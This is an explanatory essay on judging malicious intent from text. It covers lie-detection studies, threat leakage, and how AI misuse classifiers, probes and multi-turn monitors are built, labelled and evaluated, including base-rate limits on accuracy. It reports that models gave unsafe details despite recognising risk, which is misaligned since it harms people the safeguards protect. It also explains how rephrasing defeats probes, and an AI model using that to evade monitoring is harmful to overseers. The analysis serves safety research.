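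For some statements, more detail may even be a sign of lying. When Kleinberg and colleagues asked people about their weekend plans, the liars mentioned more people and places than the truth-tellers did, in both the original and the independent sample. Users who explain a request to an assistant often describe a plan too, such as what they will do once they get into an account. A reviewer who trusted the more detailed explanations could therefore believe liars over honest users.

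## From false statements to future acts

Research on lies doesn't directly show what a user will do next, which matters most for preventing harm. A thief who asks an assistant how to get into an online account without the password hasn't lied, because a question is neither true nor false. And someone who types "I'm going to kill my brother" may only be annoyed with him.

Two lines of research come closer to that question. Psychologists have compared how people describe real plans and cover stories, and other researchers have examined what violent attackers said before their attacks.

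### Real plans and cover stories

*Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?* defines a true intention as an action that someone claims they will perform and means to perform. A false intention is an action they claim they will perform but don't mean to. The reason for the lie may be harmless, such as keeping a surprise party secret. A burglar who tells nobody about his plans has no false intention to detect, because he hasn't made a claim.

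Researchers expected true plans to be more detailed than cover stories. People who mean to do something usually imagine doing it and settle some of the practical questions, while a cover story only has to be convincing in an interview.

Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues (2013), in *True and false intentions*, tested this with 70 students in Gothenburg. Half planned to buy two gifts in a shopping mall. The other half planned to leave a memory stick of "illegal" material on a shelf in one of its shops, and prepared a cover story about shopping there. Everyone had ten minutes to plan and believed they were about to set off. The researchers then stopped them, and an interviewer who didn't know who was lying asked five questions about what they intended to do and six about how they had planned it.

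Liars and truth-tellers gave equally long and detailed answers about their intentions, but truth-tellers gave longer and more detailed answers about their planning. The liars had prepared a story about going shopping but apparently hadn't prepared an account of how they decided where to shop.

*Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* (Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer, 2019) used similar questions in a more realistic setting and didn't find this difference. Participants went to a university computer room to install either a presentation program or a virus from a USB stick, and those with the virus had a cover story. Someone posing as a service-desk employee stopped them before they plugged in the stick, and the interviewer warned that they might have to pay for any damage. In the 75 usable interviews, the liars' answers were about as plausible as the truth-tellers' and, if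 anything, more detailed.

The same paper lists 13 earlier experiments on intentions, 12 of which measured how much detail people gave. Six found no difference between liars and truth-tellers. Liars gave less detail in three, including the Gothenburg experiment, and more in two. The remaining experiment, reported in *The effect of question expectedness and experience on lying about intentions* (Warmelink, Vrij and colleagues, 2012), involved interviews with 86 people about an upcoming trip. Liars gave more detail than truth-tellers about the trip's purpose, which they had expected to discuss, but less about transport. Bogaard and colleagues conclude that verbal differences between true and false intentions seem "faint and changeable".

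Plausibility has a better record, but researchers have tested it less. In the first experiment of this kind, at a British airport, passengers who lied about the purpose of their trip gave less plausible accounts than honest passengers. For *A comparison between lying about intentions and past activities*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2011) interviewed people before and after a mission to collect and deliver a package. Lies about intentions were less plausible than the truth but did not differ in detail, while lies about the completed mission differed in both. Yet people who read the transcripts judged the statements about intentions more accurately than those about the completed mission, so a lie about the future isn't always harder to spot. Plausibility is also difficult to score consistently. In the study of weekend plans by Kleinberg and colleagues, two trained coders agreed so little in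 their ratings (0.11, where 1 is perfect) that the researchers dropped the measure.

### A failed replication and a small test set

Researchers on a ferry between Portsmouth and Caen found one of the more practical cues. They asked 84 passengers, some of whom were lying about why they were travelling, to describe their timetable or plans for the day. Honest passengers mentioned more specific times, such as "half past seven". The difference was 0.54 standard deviations, and the interviews averaged 47 seconds.

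In *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018) put the timetable question to 79 passengers on a ferry to a Dutch island. This time the liars mentioned specific times slightly more often than the honest passengers, but the difference could easily be chance. They also gave more spatial details, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The new data were about 3.6 times as likely if the cue doesn't work as if it does. The original data had favoured the cue by a factor of about 3.2, so the two experiments together leave the question open.

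Automated scoring hasn't made these cues reliable. The program that classified more than 80% of weekend plans correctly had been tested on only 31 statements, of which it got 25 right. When Kleinberg and colleagues ran it on all 385 statements from their second sample, it was right 61% of the time. It identified 105 of the 194 false plans but also flagged 60 of the 191 true ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. For written flight plans, *An Investigation on the Detectability of Deceptive Intent about Flying* reports no significant difference in specificity between honest and deceptive statements, even when the researchers asked people to be as specific as possible.

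A more promising idea is that honest planners talk more about how they will do something, and liars talk more about why. Mac Giolla and colleagues found both differences. Kleinberg and colleagues found only that honest people said more about how, and Loconte and colleagues found that true plans were more concrete. If the pattern holds, an honest user who is asked to justify a request and explains her reasons at length will sound more like a liar.

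Questioning people in person may work much better than looking for cues. In an airport trial, volunteers with cover stories and real suitcases tried to get through security, with £60 extra if they succeeded. Agents who questioned passengers about their stories caught 66% of these volunteers, compared with 3% for agents who looked for suspicious signs, according to The Conversation. Ormerod, one of the investigators, recommends testing what passengers say about themselves instead of looking for suspicious behaviour, in Science News' *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers*. The 66% detection rate doesn't measure how many honest passengers the agents suspected. The volunteers also had to answer on the spot, which chat users don't.

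### Threats and attacks

Threat assessment means judging from someone's behaviour and communications whether they may carry out an attack. Much of it grew out of work by the US Secret Service. In *Assassination in the United States* (1999), Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined all 83 people known to have attacked, or approached in order to attack, a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949. None of the attackers had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand, as Reason's *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin* recounts. Fein and Vossekuil call it a myth that people who make explicit threats pose the greatest risk.

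An attacker who needs to get close to a senator has good reason not to warn the senator's guards, but he may still tell a friend. Researchers call this **leakage**, which means telling a third party about an intent to do harm. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined the histories of 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, and found leakage in 79 cases, or 46.5%. Earlier, smaller studies had reported rates between 58% and 87%. Age explains some of the variation, since 18 of the 21 shooters aged 20 or under had leaked their plans, compared with 61 of the 149 older ones.

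Many of these disclosures would have been of little use to someone reading chat logs. Only 35 of the 79 mentioned a shooting, and the others concerned violence in general. The shooter told someone in person in 52 cases and disclosed it online in only ten. However, the data go back to 1966, and a shooter today has more places to write.

Someone who writes a lot may still not reveal a planned attack in time for anyone to act. The man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 posted often on the social network Gab, but *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* identifies only his last post as leakage, and he sent it about a minute before he went in.

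Some researchers use a broader term, "leaking", which according to *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* includes interest in earlier offences and approval of them. A broader definition will cover more attackers, but also more people who are merely curious, such as historians and crime novelists.

### Why most people who disclose a plan may be harmless

Peterson and colleagues started with mass shooters and looked back, finding that nearly half had disclosed an intention to do harm. This figure alone isn't enough to work out what share of people who disclose such an intention go on to attack, because that share also depends on how many people say similar things and do nothing.

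Suppose ten of an assistant's ten million users will carry out an attack, and five of those ten tell the assistant about it. Among users who write such messages, the share who will attack then depends on how many other users write something that reads the same way.

| Harmless users who write something similar | Total disclosers | Share of disclosers who attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,005 | 0.05% |
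| 1 in 10,000 | 1,005 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 105 | 4.8% |

Five of the ten attackers disclose their plans in every row, so we can't learn from a study of attackers which row is correct. In the top row, a disclosure has a likelihood ratio of 500, far higher than that of any cue to lying, yet there are still 2,000 harmless disclosers for every attacker. Whichever row is correct, the other five attackers disclose nothing.

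The leakage rate may be too high, because after a shooting, police and journalists search the attacker's past for remarks that nobody would have noticed otherwise. It may also be too low, because if a friend reports a disclosure and the police prevent the attack, the would-be attacker never enters the data.

A disclosure can still justify a response, because the possible harm is great and talking to the person may take little effort. Peterson and colleagues found leakage more often among shooters who had received counselling or had been suicidal before the attack, and they suggest that leakage may be a cry for help. If so, some of these people may still be undecided when they speak, and the listener's response could affect what they do.

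### Reading intent in a chat

In some ways a chat is better evidence of intent than anything in the lie-detection experiments. Users sometimes state what they want to do and to whom. Bond and DePaulo's judges heard a stranger for less than a minute, while a company may have months of someone's conversations. The company could see a man move from complaining about a colleague to asking what time she leaves work.

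Requests can also reveal a user's intent because he needs a usable answer. Unlike a suspect lying to a detective, a user who misdescribes his task may get help with the wrong one. If he wants to track a particular woman's phone without her knowledge, he will probably have to mention the phone and the secrecy at some point. This constraint is weak for dual-use requests, where a thief and the property's owner need exactly the same instructions.

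Reading intent in a chat is harder in other ways. A user who asks about a weapon today may not have decided what to do with it. People also use assistants to write thrillers and to complain about their ex-husbands, and a fictional murderer's plan can look much like a real one. A reviewer usually can't interview the user, and may not know how he normally writes when angry unless he has a long history on the same account.

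Companies also seldom learn whether they judged a user correctly. If a company bans a man who was asking about poisons, it will probably never find out whether he was a novelist. It may learn of a mistake only when the case makes the news, as the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada did.

A long conversation in which the user names a target and asks increasingly practical questions is therefore probably easier to judge than the statements in most lie-detection experiments, while a single dual-use question is probably harder.

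### Which findings carry over

Testing a classifier for malicious intent requires ground truth just as much as testing a polygraph does. If a company measured its classifier against the decisions of reviewers who had seen the classifier's flags, it would repeat the mistake of the polygraph studies that relied on confessions.

The same base-rate arithmetic applies to predictions of future acts. For the most serious acts, the base rate is much lower than the one spy per 1,000 employees in the National Research Council's example. Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015* counts 56 attacks on public figures in 21 years. Minor fraud is presumably far more common, so a flag for fraud could be right much more often than a flag for assassination, even if the classifiers are equally good.

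General cues to lying are also weak evidence about future acts, and experiments on intentions add support for this. People lying about the past tend to give less detail than people telling the truth, which makes detail one of the best cues, but people lying about their plans sometimes give more. This is a good reason to distrust judgements based on how a message sounds. The lie-detection experiments didn't test judgements based on specific content, such as a request for someone's home address, so they are a much weaker objection to those.

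People distinguish lies from truths with 54% accuracy. This is only weak evidence of how accurately chat reviewers judge users' intent, because the task and conditions are different, and reviewers could do better or worse. The figure is still a reason to test reviewers before trusting them.

Results based on bodily measures don't apply to text at all. *Preventing future crimes*, a review of research on true and false intentions, treats physiological measures as one of four main approaches, but a chat log doesn't record pulse or skin conductance. The polygraph's laboratory AUC of 0.86 therefore doesn't indicate how well a text classifier can perform. Typing speed is perhaps the nearest substitute. In the second weekend-plans experiment, liars took 3.2 seconds per word and honest people 2.5, but the first experiment found no significant difference. The researchers had also disabled pasting,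 so even the liars had to type their statements.

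## What misuse classifiers measure

A misuse classifier learns what to flag from labelled examples. The labels nearly always record how a request looked to a rater, who had as little information about the sender as the classifier has. A high score would be evidence of intent if the labels instead recorded what users had intended.

### How companies build one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistants, built to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A related study, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail about training examples. The work goes roughly like this:

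1. The developers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the assistant may and may not help with.
2. A language model writes the training examples. For a set on chemical weapons, He and colleagues combined each rule with an invented persona, expert or amateur, and a situation. For each combination, the model wrote one request for prohibited information and one legitimate question on a related topic.
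3. Each example gets a label, harmful or harmless. Here the label depends on which of the two requests the researchers had asked for.
4. The developers train a model to give harmful examples high scores and harmless ones low scores.
5. They choose a threshold. In most of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues picked one that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations.

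That 0.1% reflects how many interruptions the developers were willing to cause. It isn't an estimate of how many WildChat users meant harm.

The model in step 4 may be a separate classifier, typically a small language model that reads the conversation. Developers can also skip the training and give a general-purpose language model written instructions. A cheaper option is a probe, which reads the assistant's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score:

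score = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues work through, this takes about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. But a probe has no extra information about the user, because the activations come from processing the same text that a reviewer would read.

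Companies combine these tools. In Anthropic's system, a probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then decides the outcome. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, describes a probe with two thresholds. Cases that score between the thresholds go to a prompted language model, and the probe alone decides the rest.

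### What the labels record

The intent grader in OpenAI's safe-completion research is a prompted model that rates the user's last message as benign, unclear or malicious. Yuan and colleagues caution that intent is subjective. This is true of the grader's judgement, but the sender had a purpose, and the rating can be wrong about it even if every rater would agree with it. The researchers couldn't ask the senders because the prompts were anonymous. Their human reviewers rated the safety and helpfulness of the answers, not the intent behind the questions.

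Other labels describe content rather than intent. The study by He and colleagues has "harmful intent" in its title, but a positive label means that an exchange contains harmful content. They instruct their biology classifier to flag even a hypothetical or academic discussion if it would enable real harm. This rule is sensible for a company that wants to withhold dangerous information, but it means the classifier can correctly flag a professor who intends no harm.

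The people who write the harmful examples may not be malicious. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges written by red-teamers, who attack a system so that its developers can fix it. The red-teamers asked for weapons information, presumably without wanting to build a weapon.

Labels for whole conversations have the same problem, and datasets also define a positive case differently. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets count any malicious attempt to get around an assistant's safeguards, while others count only attempts that succeed. In *TRACE* (2026), the most serious of four labels applies when a conversation shows "strong manipulation, pretense, or strategic buildup" and the latest request would need a harmful answer. To recognise pretence, a rater has to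 decide that the user's story is false, usually with nothing to check it against.

### Alarming words and familiar phrasing

A classifier can match its labels without learning what makes a request harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. On harmful prompts from two other collections, the best probe detected 43% and several detected almost none.

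One probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B flagged 0.5% of the harmful prompts in an unfamiliar collection but 5.4% of the harmless prompts in another. Among these prompts, a harmful one was about a tenth as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of about 0.1), so a flag was evidence that the prompt was harmless.

Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. A program that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar collections, usually with over 95% accuracy, so the probes didn't need to understand harm to get their high scores. The researchers also had a language model replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless sentences, but at most 17% after the model rephrased them.

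Individual words also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40–80% of the prompts in a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process" (a question about stopping a computer program).

These probes each learned from one harmful and one harmless collection. The two collections differed in phrasing as well as in danger, so the probes could use phrasing as an unusually easy shortcut. A company that pairs each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same subject, as in step 2 above, should get a better classifier.

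A misuse classifier may still react to vocabulary. He and colleagues found that probes of the kind Anthropic uses flagged harmless biology prompts even though their training data included many harmless scientific examples. One such prompt came from a supposed science-fiction writer who asked whether "Neo-Ebola" was too obviously based on the real virus. The researchers attribute these errors to the way the probes combine evidence. A streaming probe updates its score as the conversation proceeds, and its training gives the most weight to the highest-scoring stretches of text, so a few alarming words can determine the result.

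Their proposed fix bases the probe's score on more evidence. During training, the probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and is penalized for uneven scores within a harmless conversation. He and colleagues report a 35.55% improvement in the detection rate at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless conversations. They don't specify percentage points but probably mean them, because another gain they report in the same way, 16.80%, is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15% in their results. Both gains appear to be for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on biology conversations. The AUC on those conversations rose only from 0.974 to 0.982, which shows how little AUC reflects performance at a strict threshold.

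The fix helped on a test designed to expose reliance on vocabulary, but it didn't solve the problem. The researchers took 64 alarming biological terms and had a language model put them into crossword clues, translations, typo corrections and similar requests, then kept the 448 prompts that another model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on this test, and a separately trained classifier deteriorated about as much. The new probe's AUC was higher than its predecessor's by 0.015 on one model and 0.027 on another, compared with 0.008 and 0.007 on the ordinary biology conversations. Most of the probes also flagged players of *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease, who asked how to win.

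### The same task with a different purpose

The matched-prompt benchmark *OpenSafeIntent* tests assistants rather than classifiers, but assistants must draw a similar inference from the same kind of text.

Each of its 115 sets contains benign, dual-use and malicious versions of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version, for a total of 805 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended purpose and that the task hadn't changed. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets and accepted nearly all the intent labels. Their agreement shows that the purposes are easy to recognise in the text, which is expected because GPT-5.4 was instructed to put them there.

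The researchers gave the prompts to 20 models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. They counted a set as safe only if a model answered all three versions safely. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to all three versions in ten of 100 sets, and another gives one unsafe answer in each of 30 sets. Both are safe on 90% of prompts, but the first is safe on 90% of sets and the second on 70%. Similarly, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B were about equally safe on average, but GPT-5.4 was safe across more whole sets.

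The benchmark also measures each answer's utility, which is its helpfulness from 0 to 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. Average utility across the 20 models ranged from 0.23 to 0.56, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest, and the overall mean was 0.42. These scores are better than they look because the average includes malicious prompts, which often leave little room for safe help. A model that answered the benign and dual-use prompts perfectly and flatly refused the malicious ones would score 0.67.

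Small changes in wording made a large difference to whether answers were safe. Across the five wordings of each dual-use prompt, the models' answers were all safe in 53% of cases, all unsafe in 21% and mixed in 25%. Some of the mixed results may be due to chance, since many models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Of the answers that gave only high-level information on the original topic, 58% were unsafe, compared with 19% of those that turned the request into a safer task.

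Failing to recognise a risky request explains only some of the unsafe answers. The researchers showed models the same prompts again and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models, GPT-5.4 in particular, often chose a limited answer or a refusal, which means they had recognised the risk but given the unsafe details anyway.

The grades are least certain for the dual-use prompts. In a check of 120 answers, the automated grader's harm ratings on these prompts differed from the average human rating by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3. A single human rater differed from the others by 0.56.

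*OpenSafeIntent* measures how models respond when users state their intent, which matters because some users do. It doesn't measure whether models can discover intent that a user hides.

### When intent emerges over several messages

A single message may not contain enough evidence, so some monitors read the whole conversation. This works well when the harm is in the content. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studied picture stories whose hateful meaning appears only when the panels are read together. A monitor that read all the user's inputs in order caught most of these stories and raised very few false alarms. A hateful story is hateful whatever its author intended, so the monitor didn't have to infer anything that wasn't in the story.

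Judging a series of technical questions is harder. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Turn Too Late* that the same questions may come from a curious person or from someone collecting what he needs to cause harm. They therefore try to find the first turn at which the assistant's next reply would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful goal. Blocking at that turn withholds the information without interrupting the conversation before it becomes dangerous.

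To create examples, the researchers had a program question an assistant about chemistry and cybersecurity, producing 8,000 conversations with harmful goals and 8,000 with harmless ones. An evaluator that was given the goal marked the turn at which a harmful conversation contained enough information for that goal. The harmless conversations used similar technical language but had no marked turns. The researchers then trained TurnGate, a monitor that reads the conversation and the assistant's draft reply before the user sees it.

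The table below gives results for TurnGate and some alternatives. The detection rate is the share of harmful conversations that a monitor blocked in time, including those it blocked early.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, an off-the-shelf safety classifier | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, reading the user's messages and the replies | 21% | 17% | 1.2 |
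| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 59% | 35% | 1.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked to work out the user's intent | 96% | 98% | 1.0 |
| Small model trained on labels for whole conversations | 91% | 39% | 2.3 |
| TurnGate | 82% | 17% | 5.0 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest detection rate only because it blocked nearly everyone.

TurnGate was clearly the best of these monitors, but it still missed 17.7% of the harmful conversations. Half of its blocks in harmful conversations came too early. Its 17% false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless conversations were meant to be confusing. It would probably miss more harmful conversations on unfamiliar subjects. A version trained on cybersecurity missed 21% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, while one trained on chemistry missed 50% of the same conversations. The "users" were programs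 that pursued a fixed goal, whereas real people may change their minds or forget what they were asking about.

Extra context can reduce errors by revealing a purpose or a contradiction, and it can clear someone of suspicion. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests whether assistants become more helpful once a user explains the innocent reason for a question that looked harmful. However, a malicious user can offer the same explanation.

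More context also creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a monitor checks every turn and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, a harmless conversation of 20 turns has an 18% chance of at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent. The errors are probably correlated, because the same user keeps using the same vocabulary. According to He and colleagues, even their improved probe did worse on long professional conversations, where sustained technical discussion can resemble malicious planning.

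### What the published false-alarm figures count

Anthropic has published some of the few figures from real use. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, as a trial alongside normal service. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

This figure counts every flag, right or wrong. Since nearly all queries are presumably innocent, it limits the false-alarm rate per query to at most about 0.05%, far below any rate in the lie-detection research. But if a million queries produced 500 flags, the figure wouldn't show whether five or 495 of them were mistakes. It also doesn't measure the share of real weapons-related requests that the system caught. The best evidence reported on that comes from red-teamers, who found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

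The paper compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for Anthropic's first system, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals that Anthropic reported in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. It amounts to about 19 conversations and was not statistically significant. Both that announcement and Anthropic's later one describe these as refusals of harmless queries, though a random sample of traffic may include a few harmful ones. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries. Compared with that rate, the new system reduced refusals by about a third, rather than the seven-eighths implied by the 0.38% figure. Two intermediate designs refused fewer queries, 0.036% and 0.038%, but needed more compute or were easier to defeat.

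| Figure | What it counts | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Increase in refusals with Anthropic's first system | 5,000 conversations |
| 5.5% | Traffic that the newer system's probe passed to the second classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
| 0.05% | Queries that the newer system flagged for refusal | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |
| 0.1% | Flags at a threshold chosen to produce this rate | WildChat |
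| 17% | Harmless conversations that TurnGate blocked | Simulated conversations chosen to look suspicious |

Only the last row is strictly a false-alarm rate, because it is the only one where the researchers knew that the users were harmless. The probe in Anthropic's system flagged about 110 times as much traffic as the whole system did. Whether those extra flags matter depends on what the company does with them, since a user may never notice a flag that only triggers a second check.

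An average over all traffic can also hide a high rate for particular users. Suppose that 1% of a million queries concern biology or chemistry, and that all 500 flags fall on those 10,000 queries. The flag rate is then 0.05% overall but 5% for biology and chemistry queries. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they give no production figure for scientists. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* measures some of these differences by reporting false alarms separately for different kinds of traffic, including short prompts that tend to cause false alarms and a random sample of long ones.

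## Why rare and hidden intent limits accuracy

Users who plan serious harm are hard to identify, even with a well-trained classifier. They are rare, so a small false-alarm rate can produce many more false flags than true ones. Some of these users also write exactly what innocent people write, and no test based only on the text can tell them apart.

### One user in 100,000

*DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that one in 100,000 of them, or 12,000 people, is planning violence, and that a classifier judges every user once a week, detecting 90% of the planners and wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Each week it would flag 10,800 planners and about 12 million people who aren't planning violence, so roughly one flag in 1,100 would be right.

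Half the flags are right when *F* = *pD* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. In this example, *F* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%, or one false alarm for every 111,000 innocent users.

The base rate here is an assumption. OpenAI's count of police referrals can't replace it because, as Rijo points out, OpenAI gave no baseline to compare the count with. The table varies the base rate while keeping the same detection and false-alarm rates.

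| Users planning violence | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right | *F* needed for half to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,080,000 | 12.0 million | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 108,000 | 12.0 million | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,800 | 12.0 million | 0.09% | 0.0009% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,080 | 12.0 million | 0.009% | 0.00009% |

Most flags are wrong in every row of the table, but most would be right if the offence were common enough. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) discusses a classifier for abusive accounts on a platform where about 5% of accounts were apparently abusive. At that base rate, a classifier with the table's error rates would be right in 83% of its flags. The paper adds that accounts linked to child sexual abuse are probably orders of magnitude rarer, so a classifier that is usually right when it flags abuse in general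 may still be wrong in most of its flags for the worst kinds.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines this problem in computer security. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from real intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are right. Catching only 70% of the intrusions lowers that share to 58%, but wrongly flagging one innocent record in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even if the detector still catches all 20. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. He also cited research on power station and paper mill operators, which suggests that most will have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

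The 90% and 1% in the example are close to what researchers report for text classifiers. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service that caught 88.6% of harmful English cases and had a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. The classifier in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of prompts on average across seven harmless collections. The rate was zero for computer code and school mathematics but reached 6% for one collection of general instructions.

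Most of a classifier's flags can be right on its test set because the set contains so many real cases. The filter in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) detected 99.2% of cases involving violence towards others, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 93.7% of its flags were right. But about 13% of the test cases involved such violence. If only one in 100,000 did, about 0.1% of flags would be right at the same error rates.

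Much lower rates are possible, since Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% per user in the OpenAI example would still produce 600,000 false flags, or 56 for every true one.

The percentage that some classifiers report is easy to mistake for the probability of guilt. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, makes this point about software that labels an essay "98% AI-generated". It also applies to misuse classifiers. Suppose one gives a message a score of 98%, and this is the correct probability in a test set where half the messages are malicious. The odds that the message is malicious are then 49 to 1. If only one in 100,000 users is malicious, the odds for the same message are 49 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.05%.

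Showing that a false-alarm rate is as low as 0.0009% would also take a very large test. If a test on *n* innocent cases produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) uses this "rule of three" for a different error, the risks that a mental-health chatbot's monitoring misses. A sample of 600 conversations with no misses shows only that the miss rate is below about 0.5%. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.0009%, a developer would need about 333,000 innocent cases with no false alarms.

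Live traffic can supply that many cases, because the share of users a company flags roughly caps its false-alarm rate, as with Anthropic's classifiers. That share also limits how often the flags can be right. If a company flags 1% of users and one in 100,000 is malicious, at most one flag in 1,000 can be right, even if the classifier catches every malicious user. An outsider can calculate this limit from the flag rate and a guess at the share of users who are malicious.

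### Messages that look the same

The 90% detection rate may itself be out of reach for a test that sees only text. How far such a test can go depends on how differently malicious and innocent users write, which statisticians measure with the **total variation distance**. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that a malicious user sends the text *x*, and *I*(*x*) the probability that an innocent user sends it. The distance is half the sum of the gaps between the two, over every possible text:

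TV = ½ Σ |*M*(*x*) − *I*(*x*)|.

It is 0 if both groups send every text equally often, and 1 if no text ever comes from both.

A test that uses only the text amounts to a list of texts to flag. Its detection rate *D* is the sum of *M*(*x*) over the list, and its false-alarm rate *F* is the sum of *I*(*x*). The limit then follows in three steps:

1. *D* − *F* is the sum of *M*(*x*) − *I*(*x*) over the texts on the list.
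2. This sum is as large as possible when the list contains every text that malicious users are more likely to send, and nothing else.
3. *M* and *I* each add up to 1, so the gaps in favour of *M* have the same total as the gaps in favour of *I*. Each total is half the sum of all the gaps, which is TV.

Therefore *D* − *F* ≤ TV. A test that decides some cases at random is an average of several such lists, so it can't do better.

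The overlap figures given earlier for cues to lying are 1 minus this distance (TV). Schnell shows that when the two kinds of case are equally common, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV). A typical cue to lying has an overlap of 96%, so its TV is 0.04 and the best possible accuracy from using it is 52%.

Nobody has measured this distance for malicious and innocent users of an assistant, since that would require knowing who was malicious. But suppose that 70% of malicious messages are distributed exactly like innocent ones, and the other 30% contain something that gives the sender away. Any test must flag the 70% at the same rate as innocent messages, because they are the same messages. At best it flags all of the other 30%, so

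*D* ≤ 0.3 + 0.7*F*.

| False-alarm rate | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.0009% | 30% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 86% | 90% |

To catch 90% of the malicious messages, the test would have to flag 86% of the innocent ones.

A test close to this limit can still raise flags worth taking seriously. If it flagged only messages that reveal malicious intent, and innocent people never wrote anything like them, every flag would be correct, though 70% of malicious messages would get through. A company can find fewer malicious users when their messages overlap with innocent ones, and it can trust its flags less when such users are rare.

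More text may help. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that a detector can still distinguish two sources that differ only slightly if it has enough independent samples, because the total variation distance between the collections of samples approaches 1. In the example, if every conversation by a malicious user had an independent 30% chance of revealing their intent, only about 3% of malicious users would remain undetected after ten conversations. But if 70% of malicious users never write anything unusual, ten conversations are no better than one. Conversations by the same person aren't independent, so the benefit of more text is probably somewhere between these cases.

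The extra text in a conversation also doesn't always make an actual classifier more accurate. The commercial service in *SITO* caught 87.7% of harmful conversations, compared with 92.7% of harmful single messages, and its false-alarm rate was 3.1% for conversations and 1.0% for messages.

### Who gets the false alarms

The bound also applies to any particular group of innocent people. The group's false-alarm rate must be at least *D* minus the distance between its writing and the writing the test is meant to detect. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses this to explain why AI-essay detectors wrongly accuse some students much more often than others.

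Suppose the total variation distance between the messages of security testers and those of criminals who attack the same kinds of system is 0.1. A classifier that catches 80% of the criminals must then flag at least 70% of the testers. Its overall false-alarm rate can still be tiny, because few users are security testers.

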